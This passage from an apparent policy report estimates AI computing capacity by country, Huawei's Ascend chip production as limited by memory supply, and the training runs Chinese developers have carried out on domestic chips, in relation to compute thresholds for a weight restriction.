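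Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how the estimate was made. Analysts counted and measured the cooling units on four buildings, one of them not yet running, and used the amount of heat the units could remove to estimate a power capacity of 286 megawatts. A 304-megawatt electrical substation and 230 megawatts of backup generators suggest that this is about right. The analysts estimated the number and type of chips from Huawei's sales, allowing for installation time. They arrived at about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs, each equal to roughly three-quarters of an H100, and 8,000 older 910Bs. Epoch also assumes that only 76 percent of the racks are in use, the figure reported for the surrounding district. If every rack were full, the site would have about 107,000 H100-equivalents, still less than a tenth of Colossus 2.

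Horinger could complete a training run of about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days if Huawei gave the whole campus to one developer and could link its buildings. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take about six months at Horinger and under two weeks at Colossus 2.

The largest concentration outside these two countries is in Malaysia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* finds that data centres in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. It also finds that three Johor sites account for about 94 percent of the overseas capacity linked to Chinese tenants. At least one of the three must therefore have more than 200,000 H100-equivalents. The remaining sites in the table are planned sites from Epoch's register, and their sizes are mostly guesses based on the expected power supply.

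| Country | Site | H100-equivalents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Colossus 2 | about 1.2 million | running |
| Malaysia | three sites in Johor | at least 650,000 in total | running |
| China | Horinger | 81,000 | running |
| India | Reliance, Jamnagar | 1.1 million | planned for 2027 |
| France | Fluidstack campus | 1.3 million | planned for 2028 |
| Saudi Arabia | DataVolt, Neom | 510,000 | planned for 2028 |
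| South Korea | 3-gigawatt campus | 5.1 million | planned for 2028 |
| United Arab Emirates | Stargate UAE, second phase | 2.5 million | planned for 2029 |

The United States, China and Malaysia each have a running site that meets the threshold of 32,000 H100s, the size needed for 10²⁶ FLOP. Indonesia is probably close, with around 40,000 at Batam. Only the United States and Malaysia meet a threshold of 160,000. If developers build the planned sites on time, India, France, Saudi Arabia and South Korea will join them by the end of 2028, and the United Arab Emirates a year later. China would still narrowly miss a strict 90-day limit, because Huawei's campus at Wuhu, which Epoch expects to reach 151,000 by the end of 2027, would need 96 days. That gap is too small to justify a policy that treats Malaysia as capable and China as incapable.

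The tenants in Johor are probably Chinese, so those chips add more to China's ability to train models than to Malaysia's. American companies will help run the campus in the Emirates, and the American government could probably stop them from serving a particular customer. In France, however, the register lists a domestic developer, Mistral, as the campus's user.

The list of running sites is also incomplete. Europe has about 5 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Europe 2031, which would have been around a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Several European countries may already have the 32,000 chips for a smaller run, spread over more than one site. Europe 2031 forecasts that Europe's share will still be only slightly above 5 percent in 2031, but by then that would be almost 21 gigawatts, more than two-thirds of the world total at the start of 2026.

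### What one developer can gather

A country's total chip count does not show how many chips any one developer can use for a single training run, even in the United States. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI could use about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Anthropic at least 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. Google and Meta together owned a third of the world's AI compute, but much of it ran recommendation systems and advertising, or served Google's cloud customers. The five developers together probably used less than half of the world's compute, and they had to divide their share among training, research and serving users.

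The other half matters because it can change hands quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. That contract moved almost twice the compute needed for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from one developer to another. A wealthy newcomer could in principle do the same, if the owner and the American government agreed. Such deals may get harder as the leaders absorb more of the supply. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent of the world's compute and grew at OpenAI's pace while the world's growth held steady, they would use about 80 percent within five years.

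The gap between total compute and compute available for training may be even larger in China. Of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's calculation from workloads, only about 128,000 are for training and research. At the utilisation assumed above, all of China's developers together would have enough compute for one training run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP every 90 days.

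## Production estimates: how many AI chips China can make itself

Legal imports, smuggled chips and rented chips all depend on foreign suppliers, so foreign governments can at least try to cut them off. Those governments have much less control over chips made in China. If Chinese factories can make enough chips for a frontier training run, China remains a potential holdout however well other countries police the trade in finished chips.

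The most detailed estimate is Epoch AI's 2026 model of Huawei's production. Its median for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would therefore be just under 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power. Even at the extremes of the model's ranges, the figure reaches only 6 percent.

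### From memory to chips to computing power

The model starts with memory because Epoch AI thinks the memory supply determines how many chips Huawei can finish. It lists the memory available to Huawei in 2026 by source and matches each source to the chip that can use it.

The Ascend 950PR uses slower, cheaper memory, probably similar to the LPDDR found in phones, which CXMT already produces in large quantities. The older 910C uses foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that Chinese firms stockpiled in 2024. The 950DT has the same logic as the 950PR but needs a newer kind of HBM, which has to come from CXMT, from a smaller Chinese company called XMC, or from smugglers.

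| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | low-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| 910C | foreign stockpile | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | CXMT and XMC | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | smuggled | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |
| All | | 1,500,000 | | 870,000 |

An H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second and a 950 at about 1,000 trillion, a ratio of 0.51. The 910C does not support that arithmetic, so its comparison with the H100 uses 16-bit speeds. The rows add up to slightly less than the model's median of 880,000.

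Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in the last months of 2024, before new American controls took effect. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent, or 10.4 million, went to Huawei. A 910C holds eight stacks and the older 910B holds four, but a fifth of the packages fail, so each working 910C uses an average of ten stacks and each working 910B uses five. Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used 6.1 million stacks for 610,000 910Cs and 1.5 million for 300,000 910Bs. That leaves 2.8 million, enough for another 280,000 910Cs. The model adds 150,000 more, on the assumption that smuggled memory replaced part of the stockpile in 2025, and projects that the stockpile will run out by the end of 2026.

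The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate. Epoch AI treats unusually high revenue at two Samsung distributors as sales of restricted memory to China, assumes a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. Leaving out all the chips that depend on smuggled memory would lower the total to about 1.27 million chips and 720,000 H100-equivalents, still about 3 percent of Nvidia's output. The largest row comes from a press report of how many 950PRs Huawei planned to ship, not from a memory calculation.

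### Why the chips are slower

SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it has to make Huawei's chips with repeated exposures to deep ultraviolet light. Denser chips need more exposures. Each one takes machine time and has to line up with the earlier ones, so adding exposures reduces the number of wafers SMIC can make each month, raises costs and increases the chance of a fault.

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits about 224 million. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20 percent and the company to stay in the 5–7 nanometre class until at least the end of the decade. (These class names refer to generations of technology and no longer measure any part of a transistor.) TSMC will keep improving too, so its chips should remain about twice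 as dense as SMIC's.

Huawei could make up for low density with larger dies, a die being a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer. But large dies are more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall randomly across a wafer, the share of dies without one, called the yield, is

yield = exp(−defects per unit of area × die area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres with an assumed yield of 70 percent. The same density of defects gives these yields for larger dies:

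| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone chip | 137 | 70% |
| One of the two logic dies in an Ascend 950 | about 400 | 35% |
| One of the two logic dies in an Ascend 910C | about 665 | 18% |
| Close to the largest die a machine can print | 800 | 12% |

Moving from the 910C to the 950 doubles the yield and increases the number of dies on each wafer about 1.7 times, so SMIC would get roughly 3.3 times as many good dies per wafer. Each 950 has two-thirds of a 910C's computing power, but a wafer of 950s would provide more than twice as much in total as a wafer of 910Cs.

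This helps explain why Huawei's new chip is slower than its old one. McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, suggests that the decline could mean Chinese factories are struggling to make powerful chips at scale. Smaller dies would be a sensible response. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, cite reports that put SMIC's yields on its 7-nanometre process below 50 percent, against 90 percent at TSMC. SMIC's yields are not public, however, and chipmakers can often sell a die with its faulty parts switched off.

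### Why memory runs short first

A stack of HBM consists of eight or more thinned memory dies joined by thousands of tiny vertical connections. CXMT is already the world's fourth-largest maker of ordinary memory, but HBM also requires precise stacking, cooling, packaging and testing, according to *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* in Tom's Hardware. The share of stacks that work falls with each added layer. If each layer and its connections came out right 90 percent of the time, only 43 percent of eight-layer stacks would work, and 28 percent of twelve-layer ones.

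*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, a late October 2026 Reuters report carried by The Standard, cites two unnamed sources on yields. Only 20 to 30 percent of CXMT's output of HBM3E, an advanced generation of high-bandwidth memory, meets specifications, compared with around 70 percent at SK Hynix. At a 25 percent yield, CXMT has to process almost three times as much material as SK Hynix to make the same number of good chips. One of the sources also said CXMT's HBM3E performs more like the previous generation.

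Logic dies were apparently easier to get than HBM. McGuire cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies in 2025, but that a shortage of HBM would limit it to between 200,000 and 300,000 finished chips. At two dies per chip, 1.5 million dies would have been enough for 750,000 910Cs.

Prices also suggest a shortage of memory. China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) reports that Huawei raised its indicated price for the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000). Nvidia's B300 costs only slightly more, at $40,000 by Epoch AI's estimate, and is nearly seven times as fast in 4-bit arithmetic. According to Stan's *HBM smuggling* (2026), Huawei has told some customers to find their own HBM.

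### The foreign parts inside the 910C

Engineers who took apart the 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, found logic dies made by TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Epoch AI says that Huawei used a shell company to buy about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024, despite American export controls. Blablová and Rahman estimate that Huawei got over 2 million dies this way, while McGuire estimates nearly 3 million. Each 910C uses two dies, so that would be enough for 1 to 1.5 million chips before losses.

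A teardown covers only the chips that engineers opened, so it can't establish what share of all 910Cs had foreign parts. But its findings and the stockpile together make Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 a poor measure of what China can make without foreign help. In the 2026 estimate, only the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM, and probably the 950PRs, have both Chinese logic and Chinese memory.

Even the figure of 240,000 may be too high. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November 2026 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume, and that Huawei did not name the maker of the HBM it sells under its own brand. Removing these chips from the estimate would leave about 750,000 H100-equivalents. This would hardly change the comparison with Nvidia in 2026, but it would matter much more for later years, when Chinese HBM has to replace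 the stockpile.

### Checking the estimate

Shipment data gives some support to the figure of 1.5 million chips. The market research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei AI chips shipped in the first half of 2026 (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*). Huawei would have to ship more than 900,000 in the second half to reach 1.5 million. That would be a steep increase, but shipments seem to have risen similarly in 2025, when IDC counted just over 300,000 in the first half and Epoch AI estimates 800,000 for the whole year.

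McGuire made a separate estimate in December 2025, based on Huawei's and Nvidia's published roadmaps and public reports of production. In his median case, Huawei makes 1 million chips in 2026, which together have under 3 percent of the computing power of Nvidia's. In his aggressive case, it makes 2 million, with 4 percent. The other study's estimate of 1.5 million is halfway between the two. The studies share some sources, including Huawei's roadmap, so they are not fully independent.

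Earlier forecasts of Huawei's output were mostly too low. In June 2025 the American government predicted 200,000 Chinese AI chips for the year, and people familiar with Huawei's plans expected 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire deliberately assumed a high figure of 800,000, twice the highest public estimate of Huawei's output. That is now Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025. Foreign parts probably account for much of the unexpected output, and Huawei may not be able to obtain as many again. Still, the earlier errors are a reason for some caution about forecasts that Huawei's output will stay flat.

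### Projections to 2030

Epoch AI estimates how many AI chips Huawei could make in 2027 and 2028 using only Chinese HBM. The main input is the number of wafers CXMT starts each month for HBM, which SemiAnalysis expects to rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026, 55,000 at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Epoch assumes five months between starting a wafer and finishing a chip. It also assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65 percent in 2028 as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. Finally, it assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much HBM as CXMT and that Huawei gets all of it.

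The result for 2028 is almost 1 million H100-equivalents, about 1 percent of what Nvidia would produce. This is only slightly more than the 880,000 estimated for 2026, but the 2028 figure leaves out chips made with smuggled HBM or low-bandwidth memory, which make up almost half of the 2026 total. Epoch AI sees no sign in Huawei's roadmap of more chips like the 950PR. However, ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* reports that Huawei plans an Ascend 960PR for the third quarter of 2027. If that chip also uses low-bandwidth memory, as its name suggests, Huawei's output in 2028 could be well above 1 million.

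The cause of the gap changes over these years. It can be split into two factors:

gap in computing power = gap in usable memory × gap in computing power per gigabyte

In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which together give it almost 200 times as much total computing power. In 2028, the factors are 11 and 9, so the total gap is about 100 times. The memory gap shrinks because CXMT will have more wafers and better yields by then. The gap in computing power per gigabyte grows because Nvidia moves to much faster chips, and an HBM shortage may lead it to put less memory on each one. Huawei could also pair more logic with each gigabyte, but it would then need more wafers from SMIC, and logic could become the bottleneck.

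The gap is smaller when measured by memory bandwidth, which is how fast chips can move data to and from memory. By this measure, Huawei's output using Chinese HBM would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's in 2028. Bandwidth is a better measure for chips that answer users' questions one token at a time than for chips that train models.

The projection for 2030 is much rougher. Epoch AI assumes that Chinese companies will start 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30 percent of them for HBM, 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. It also guesses the specifications of the Ascend 980, the chip Huawei would be making, from the trend in earlier models. Under these assumptions, Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, or 12 to 18 percent of Nvidia's expected output in 2028. The wafer assumption is generous, since some forecasts are for only 1.4 million a month. Scaling Huawei's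 output down in proportion would give 8 to 13 million H100-equivalents.

Smuggling on an enormous scale would not close the gap either. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it got from Chinese suppliers, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, or 11 percent of Nvidia's. The memory would cost over $40 billion, and Epoch AI considers a trade of that size implausible.

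### Huawei's case

Huawei accepts that its chips are slower than Nvidia's and tries to compensate by connecting more of them. Nvidia's current racks link 72 chips so that all of them can send data at full speed at once. Huawei already sells a system of 384 chips and planned to start shipping the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which links up to 8,192 chips, in the fourth quarter of 2026. A version with 15,488 chips is due a year later.

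The Atlas 950 connects 64 chips in each rack, 16 racks in each 1,024-chip pod, and eight pods through another layer of switches. Each chip can send about as much data into the network as an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but data for distant chips passes through shared links that may be congested. The system works best if software keeps most of the traffic between neighbours. Some mixture-of-experts models may suit it because their experts can be spread over many chips and the messages between them are small. Huawei hasn't published the figures needed to judge how the network performs when distant chips exchange a lot of data.

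Linking chips also doesn't increase their number. McGuire argues that Huawei could build only about 600 of these SuperPoDs by the end of 2027, even on his aggressive assumptions, while Nvidia would make almost 300,000 of its racks. Although 600 is a small number for a company competing with Nvidia, it is more than enough for a country to train one model. A fully equipped SuperPoD has the rated computing power of about 4,100 H100s, so eight of them would exceed the 32,000 H100s needed to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

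Part of Huawei's roadmap is ahead of schedule. ServerNews reports that the Ascend 960DT is due in early 2027, while the roadmap that McGuire used scheduled the first 960 for the fourth quarter of that year. The Ascend 970, still due in 2028, should have four times the 950's computing power. SMIC's next process provides only a small part of that increase, so Huawei will need larger dies or more dies in each package. A single failure will then waste more silicon and memory. The 970 should have only twice the memory of the larger version of the 950DT, so if Huawei succeeds, it will get about twice as much computing power per gigabyte of memory.

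Huawei's longer-term plan, LogicFolding, is to stack logic dies, which fits more transistors on the same area without making them smaller. Its 2026 phone chip already does this in part, and Huawei reports that it has 54 percent more transistors per square millimetre than the previous chip. AI chips are harder to stack because they are larger and hotter. At the yields in the table above, if the factory stacked dies without testing them first, about half of two-die stacks of phone chips would work, but only about 1 percent of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would. Testing the dies and stacking only good ones would raise both shares. Huawei plans the first stacked Ascend for 2030, two years after Nvidia is expected to stack much denser dies.

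China's suppliers are expanding too. *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that SMIC's quarterly revenue reached a record $3.19 billion and that CXMT's rose sevenfold in a year, to $17.8 billion. Both companies therefore have money to invest, but part of CXMT's increase comes from a worldwide shortage that raised the price of ordinary memory. The shortage also makes it more costly for CXMT to divert wafers to HBM, because it could use them to make ordinary memory and sell that at a high price. OhmyNews, a South Korean news site, says that CXMT plans to use 20 percent of its capacity for HBM in 2026, a share that SemiAnalysis does not expect before 2028. If the OhmyNews report is right and the yields hold up, the projections for Huawei are too low.

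Other Chinese designers add to the total. In the IDC data, Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7 percent of the 2 million AI chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026, Cambricon 5 percent, Baidu's Kunlunxin 4 percent and Hygon 3 percent. Together they shipped about 380,000 chips, two-thirds as many as Huawei. If these chips were as powerful as Huawei's on average, including them would raise the Chinese total for 2026 from under 4 percent of Nvidia's output to about 6 percent. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports that the two companies are likely to take more of the market from Nvidia. However, the Chinese designers compete for the same scarce HBM, so growth at one can reduce output at another.

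A Chinese EUV machine could eventually remove SMIC's main handicap. Epoch AI thinks China will probably not succeed in building advanced lithography machines until after 2030. The Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức reports in *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* that Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, acknowledges that Chinese chipmaking still has to rely on deep ultraviolet light. Even earlier success would probably make little difference to output in the next two or three years, while memory limits the number of chips.

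### Enough for one training run

These comparisons with Nvidia measure whether China can compete with the United States in total computing power. A country holding out against a weight restriction has an easier task, since it needs only enough chips to train one model above the level the restriction sets.

For each row, the table shows how long a training run would take using all of that row's chips at once. Like the previous section, it assumes that chips sustain about 40 percent of their rated speed.

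| Huawei chips made in 2026 | H100-equivalents | 10²⁶ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 880,000 | 3 days | 16 days | 33 days |
| Only those with HBM | 490,000 | 6 days | 29 days | 59 days |
| Only those with Chinese HBM | 120,000 | 24 days | 4 months | 8 months |

The middle row leaves out the 950PR. Huawei designed that chip for the stage of inference in which a model reads a user's prompt, and its slow memory may make it a poor choice for training. The last row is close to what China could do if the stockpile were empty and smuggling had stopped. Even then, the chips produced in one year could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in less than a month.

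Real projects would take longer than these times. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, tested the 910C and found that it delivers about 60 percent of an H100's performance, instead of the 76 percent that its rated speed suggests. Large clusters lose more speed to communication and failures. If the chips sustained 20 percent of their rated speed instead of 40, every time in the table would double. Software problems can also stop a training run, and the table leaves out the experiments done beforehand.

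The chips are also spread among many owners. Blablová and Rahman calculated in 2025 that Huawei's chips could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations a year. They doubted that this was enough for a leading model, because dozens of developers shared the chips, used many of them for inference and got poor performance from large clusters. How much this dispersion matters depends on whether the Chinese government or a large company concentrates the chips. OhmyNews reports that DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 950DTs, half of the estimated production for 2026, at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. They would equal about 81,000 H100s and could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about five weeks at 40 percent utilisation. However, the report links the order to running models for users, and no one has independently confirmed it.

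Production matters more if the restriction's compute threshold rises with the frontier. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018, according to McGuire. If such a run takes 10²⁷ FLOP in 2026, at that rate it would take about 1.8 × 10²⁸ in 2028. The 1 million H100-equivalents that Huawei could make that year with Chinese HBM would need about 17 months to complete it. Chips from earlier years would help, but an output of about 1 million a year would increase the stock by a smaller percentage each year. China's own production could therefore be far too small to keep up with the frontier but still easily large enough to reach a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

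China's chip production is unlikely to create many holdouts in other countries soon. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, says the company cannot meet demand even in China and has no plans for large-scale exports, though ServerNews reports that it supplies a small number of foreign customers. A country that the United States refuses to supply cannot yet count on buying a frontier cluster from Huawei instead.

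## Training reports: large models trained on Chinese chips

The best evidence on whether Chinese chips can train large models comes from developers who have tried it. Production figures show only a cluster's theoretical computing power. In a training run, thousands of chips have to exchange results continually for weeks, and a fault in one can hold up all the others. Only a few developers have described their attempts, and most of the details come from them.

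### Huawei's Pangu models

Huawei published reports on two similarly named large models in spring 2025. One of them, Pangu Ultra, is a dense model with 135 billion parameters. Huawei reports training it on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips (*Pangu Ultra*, 2025). The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives 6 × (135 × 10⁹) × (13.2 × 10¹²), or about 1.07 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Huawei reports a utilisation above 50 percent. If the chips were Ascend 910Bs, rated at about 3.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the run would have taken about 80 days at 50 percent utilisation without interruptions.

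The other model, Pangu Ultra MoE, is a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters. Huawei's *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) reports a utilisation of 30 percent on about 6,000 Ascend chips, up from 18.9 percent on about 4,000 before Huawei's engineers improved the software. The reported training speed rose from 0.61 million to 1.46 million tokens a second, which matches the 2.4-fold increase expected from 1.5 times as many chips at about 1.6 times the utilisation. At the higher speed, training on 10 trillion tokens would take about 79 days.

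Mixture-of-experts models are harder to train efficiently because the experts sit on different chips. Each token must travel to its experts and back, and chips whose experts receive few tokens wait for those whose experts receive many. Huawei's engineers reduced the slow traffic between machines, had chips calculate while data was in transit, and moved experts between chips to even out the work. They also split the layers more evenly among groups of chips, which cut the share of time chips spent waiting for the previous group from 19 to 10.5 percent.

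Huawei also designed the model around the chip. Ascend chips have a lot of arithmetic power relative to the speed of their memory and network, so they work best on models with wide layers. Huawei simulated about 10,000 designs and chose one that kept the chips busy. A developer whose model suits Nvidia's chips might therefore have to redesign it to get similar results on Ascend.

Huawei says Pangu Ultra MoE performs about as well as DeepSeek R1, a leading Chinese model of January 2025. But Huawei sells the chips the model was trained on and knows them better than any customer does, so its results are probably close to the best anyone could have achieved with them at the time.

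### DeepSeek's R2 and V4

The Financial Times reported in August 2025, citing unnamed people, that the Chinese authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train R2, the successor to R1, on Ascend chips. Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a successful training run. It went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for inference. This happened within months of Huawei's own reports, so apparently even a very capable customer could fail with the same family of chips that Huawei had used successfully.

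DeepSeek released a preview of its next large model, V4, on 24 April 2026. It had adapted the model to run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and press reports said it also used them for some of the training. Neither company has said which stage. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Tech Buzz China and Cunningham, 2026) looks for clues in a leaked transcript of an investor meeting. In the transcript, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said that the company had an allocation of about 16,000 Huawei chips, which he considered equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's.

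Tech Buzz China and Cunningham conclude that a fleet of this size could handle DeepSeek's current inference and much of its post-training, which consists largely of generating and scoring answers. They find no proof that DeepSeek used the fleet to pretrain V4.

If DeepSeek pretrained V4 on Chinese chips at all, it probably used chips older than Huawei's newest, the Ascend 950 series. According to Epoch AI, the 950 series entered mass production only in the first quarter of 2026, which left very little time for pretraining and post-training before April. A fleet of 16,000 of these chips would have been large enough. At the training speeds that Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume, it could train a model the size of V4 Pro, the larger version, with about 49 billion active parameters, on 35 trillion tokens in a little over two months.

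### Meituan's LongCat-2.0

Meituan, a food-delivery company that started its AI team in 2023, has made the strongest claim. On 30 June 2026 it released LongCat-2.0 and said it had trained the model from scratch on 50,000 Chinese chips, according to Reuters' *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*. GMT8 Press cites insiders who put the number at 50,000 to 60,000.

Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active for each token, though the number varies with the input. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025), on an earlier Meituan model, describes "zero-computation experts", which let the model do less arithmetic on less important tokens. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 on more than 35 trillion tokens and says no training problem forced it to return to an earlier saved version.

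These figures are enough to estimate the compute:

6 × (48 × 10⁹) × (35 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP

LongCat-2.0 therefore took about as much compute as Pangu Ultra had a year earlier, although it has more total parameters and Meituan used six times as many chips.

To estimate how long the run took, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham had to guess which chip Meituan used and how well it performed:

days = compute ÷ (chips × rated speed × utilisation × productive share of time × 86,400)

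The estimate of training time assumes 50,000 chips like the 910B and takes its 30 percent utilisation from Pangu Ultra MoE. It ranges from 27 days, if the cluster makes progress 75 percent of the time after allowing for failures and restarts, to 51 days, if it makes progress 40 percent of the time. The central estimate is about 33 days, which corresponds to roughly 60 percent.

Huawei measured about 243 tokens a second per chip on Pangu Ultra MoE's cluster. At that rate, 50,000 chips would process 35 trillion tokens in 33 days, not counting interruptions. This is only a rough check, and the exact match is partly luck, because the two models need different amounts of computation per token.

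Meituan has not published the exact duration, the utilisation or the failure rate. *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's launch post by the browser company Tabbit, says that pretraining took more than a month and that failures fell by more than 70 percent. Without the starting rate, that percentage does not show how often the cluster failed.

The model card also gives a rough indication of how long pretraining took, but its wording changed. An early version described pretraining as taking "millions of accelerator-hours", while Nugraha (2026), in *LongCat 2.0*, quotes it as "millions of accelerator-days". The unit must be days, because even ten million accelerator-hours would be only about eight days on 50,000 chips, and 910Bs would have had to sustain about three-quarters of their rated speed to finish in that time. Two million accelerator-days would be 40 days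 on the same number of chips, slightly longer than the central estimate.

The identity of the chip is also uncertain. Nugraha points out that Meituan's English launch post doesn't name the chipmaker or call the chips Chinese, and that the claim that they are Chinese comes from the company's WeChat statement. According to the post, each accelerator has much less memory than the 80 gigabytes of Nvidia's H800. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham infer from this that the chip is not Huawei's 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and suggest that it is the 910B, which has 64. Tabbit reports that online commenters thought it was the 910C because Meituan thanked the makers of Huawei's communication software.

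Both could be partly right. Meituan grouped its chips into "superpods" of up to 48 machines. With eight chips per machine, a superpod would have 384, the same number as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, which uses 910Cs. A 910C consists of two dies with 64 gigabytes of memory each, and software can treat each die as a separate accelerator. If Meituan counted each die as a chip, it used about 25,000 complete 910Cs. The estimated duration would hardly change, because one die of a 910C is about as fast as a 910B.

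### How good LongCat-2.0 is

LongCat-2.0 performed close to the best American models of the previous few months, according to Meituan's own results. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, it scored 59.5 percent, compared with 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It trailed Opus 4.8 on seven of the ten tests in Meituan's table. Meituan ran most of its model's tests itself and took most of its competitors' scores from their own reports, so the models were not tested under the same conditions.

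Independent results for LongCat-2.0 are less favourable. Opper's *LongCat 2.0*, a page that compiles test scores, ranks the model 186th of 633 and lists its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, as 78 percent. Meituan reports 88.9 percent. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham place the model near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller and cheaper models. LongCat-2.0 is useful, particularly for coding, but it is not a frontier model.

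A weak result from a model trained on Huawei's 910B may have little to do with the chip. The 910B does the same arithmetic as an Nvidia chip, only more slowly, so the cause could equally be the data, the post-training or a young team. The hardware does limit how much compute a developer can use and how many ideas it can test before the main training run.

### A run the size of Kimi K3

Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is closer to the frontier. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham believe Moonshot still reserves Nvidia hardware for its most important training runs, so they estimated how long a run of K3's size would take on Huawei's chips.

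K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active for each token. Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens it used for training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham assume 35 trillion, the same as for LongCat-2.0, and estimate that training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The simple formula gives 2.2 × 10²⁵, but this difference is small compared with the uncertainty about the token count, since twice as many tokens would double the estimate.

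| Cluster | Time for a K3-sized run |
|---|---|
| 27,000 Ascend 950DTs | 90 days |
| 50,000 Ascend 950DTs | 49 days (range 33 to 146) |
| 81,000 Ascend 950DTs | 30 days |
| 50,000 Nvidia GB300s | about 5 days |

The 950DT was not due until the last quarter of 2026, so nobody had yet tested these figures in a run of this size. Fifty thousand chips would be about a sixth of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

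The 49-day estimate implies that each 950DT performs about 1.1 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 11 percent of its rated 8-bit speed. The training times in the previous section's table are based on almost twice as many useful operations a second for the same chip. At the lower rate, those times would nearly double, and a 10²⁶ FLOP run on the 2026 chips with Chinese memory would take about six weeks instead of 24 days.

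If the estimate is right, K3 took only about a quarter of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which a 2023 American executive order required developers to report their training runs. A weight restriction that applied only above 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining would therefore not cover K3, even though some Western commentators call it frontier-class.

### Why the gap is wider in training

Liang's ratio of four Huawei chips to one of Nvidia's is reasonable for inference but too favourable to Huawei for training. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate how many Huawei chips it takes to match one GB300:

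| Measure | Huawei chips per GB300 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity and bandwidth | about 2 |
| Rated computing speed | about 5 |
| Inference in practice | 3 to 5 |
| Training in practice | 8 to 10 |

When a model generates an answer, the chip has to read the active weights from memory for each new token but does relatively little arithmetic with them. Memory speed is therefore often the limit, and Nvidia's lead in memory speed is only about twofold. Inference is also easy to divide among groups of chips that serve different users, and a failure in one group need not stop the others.

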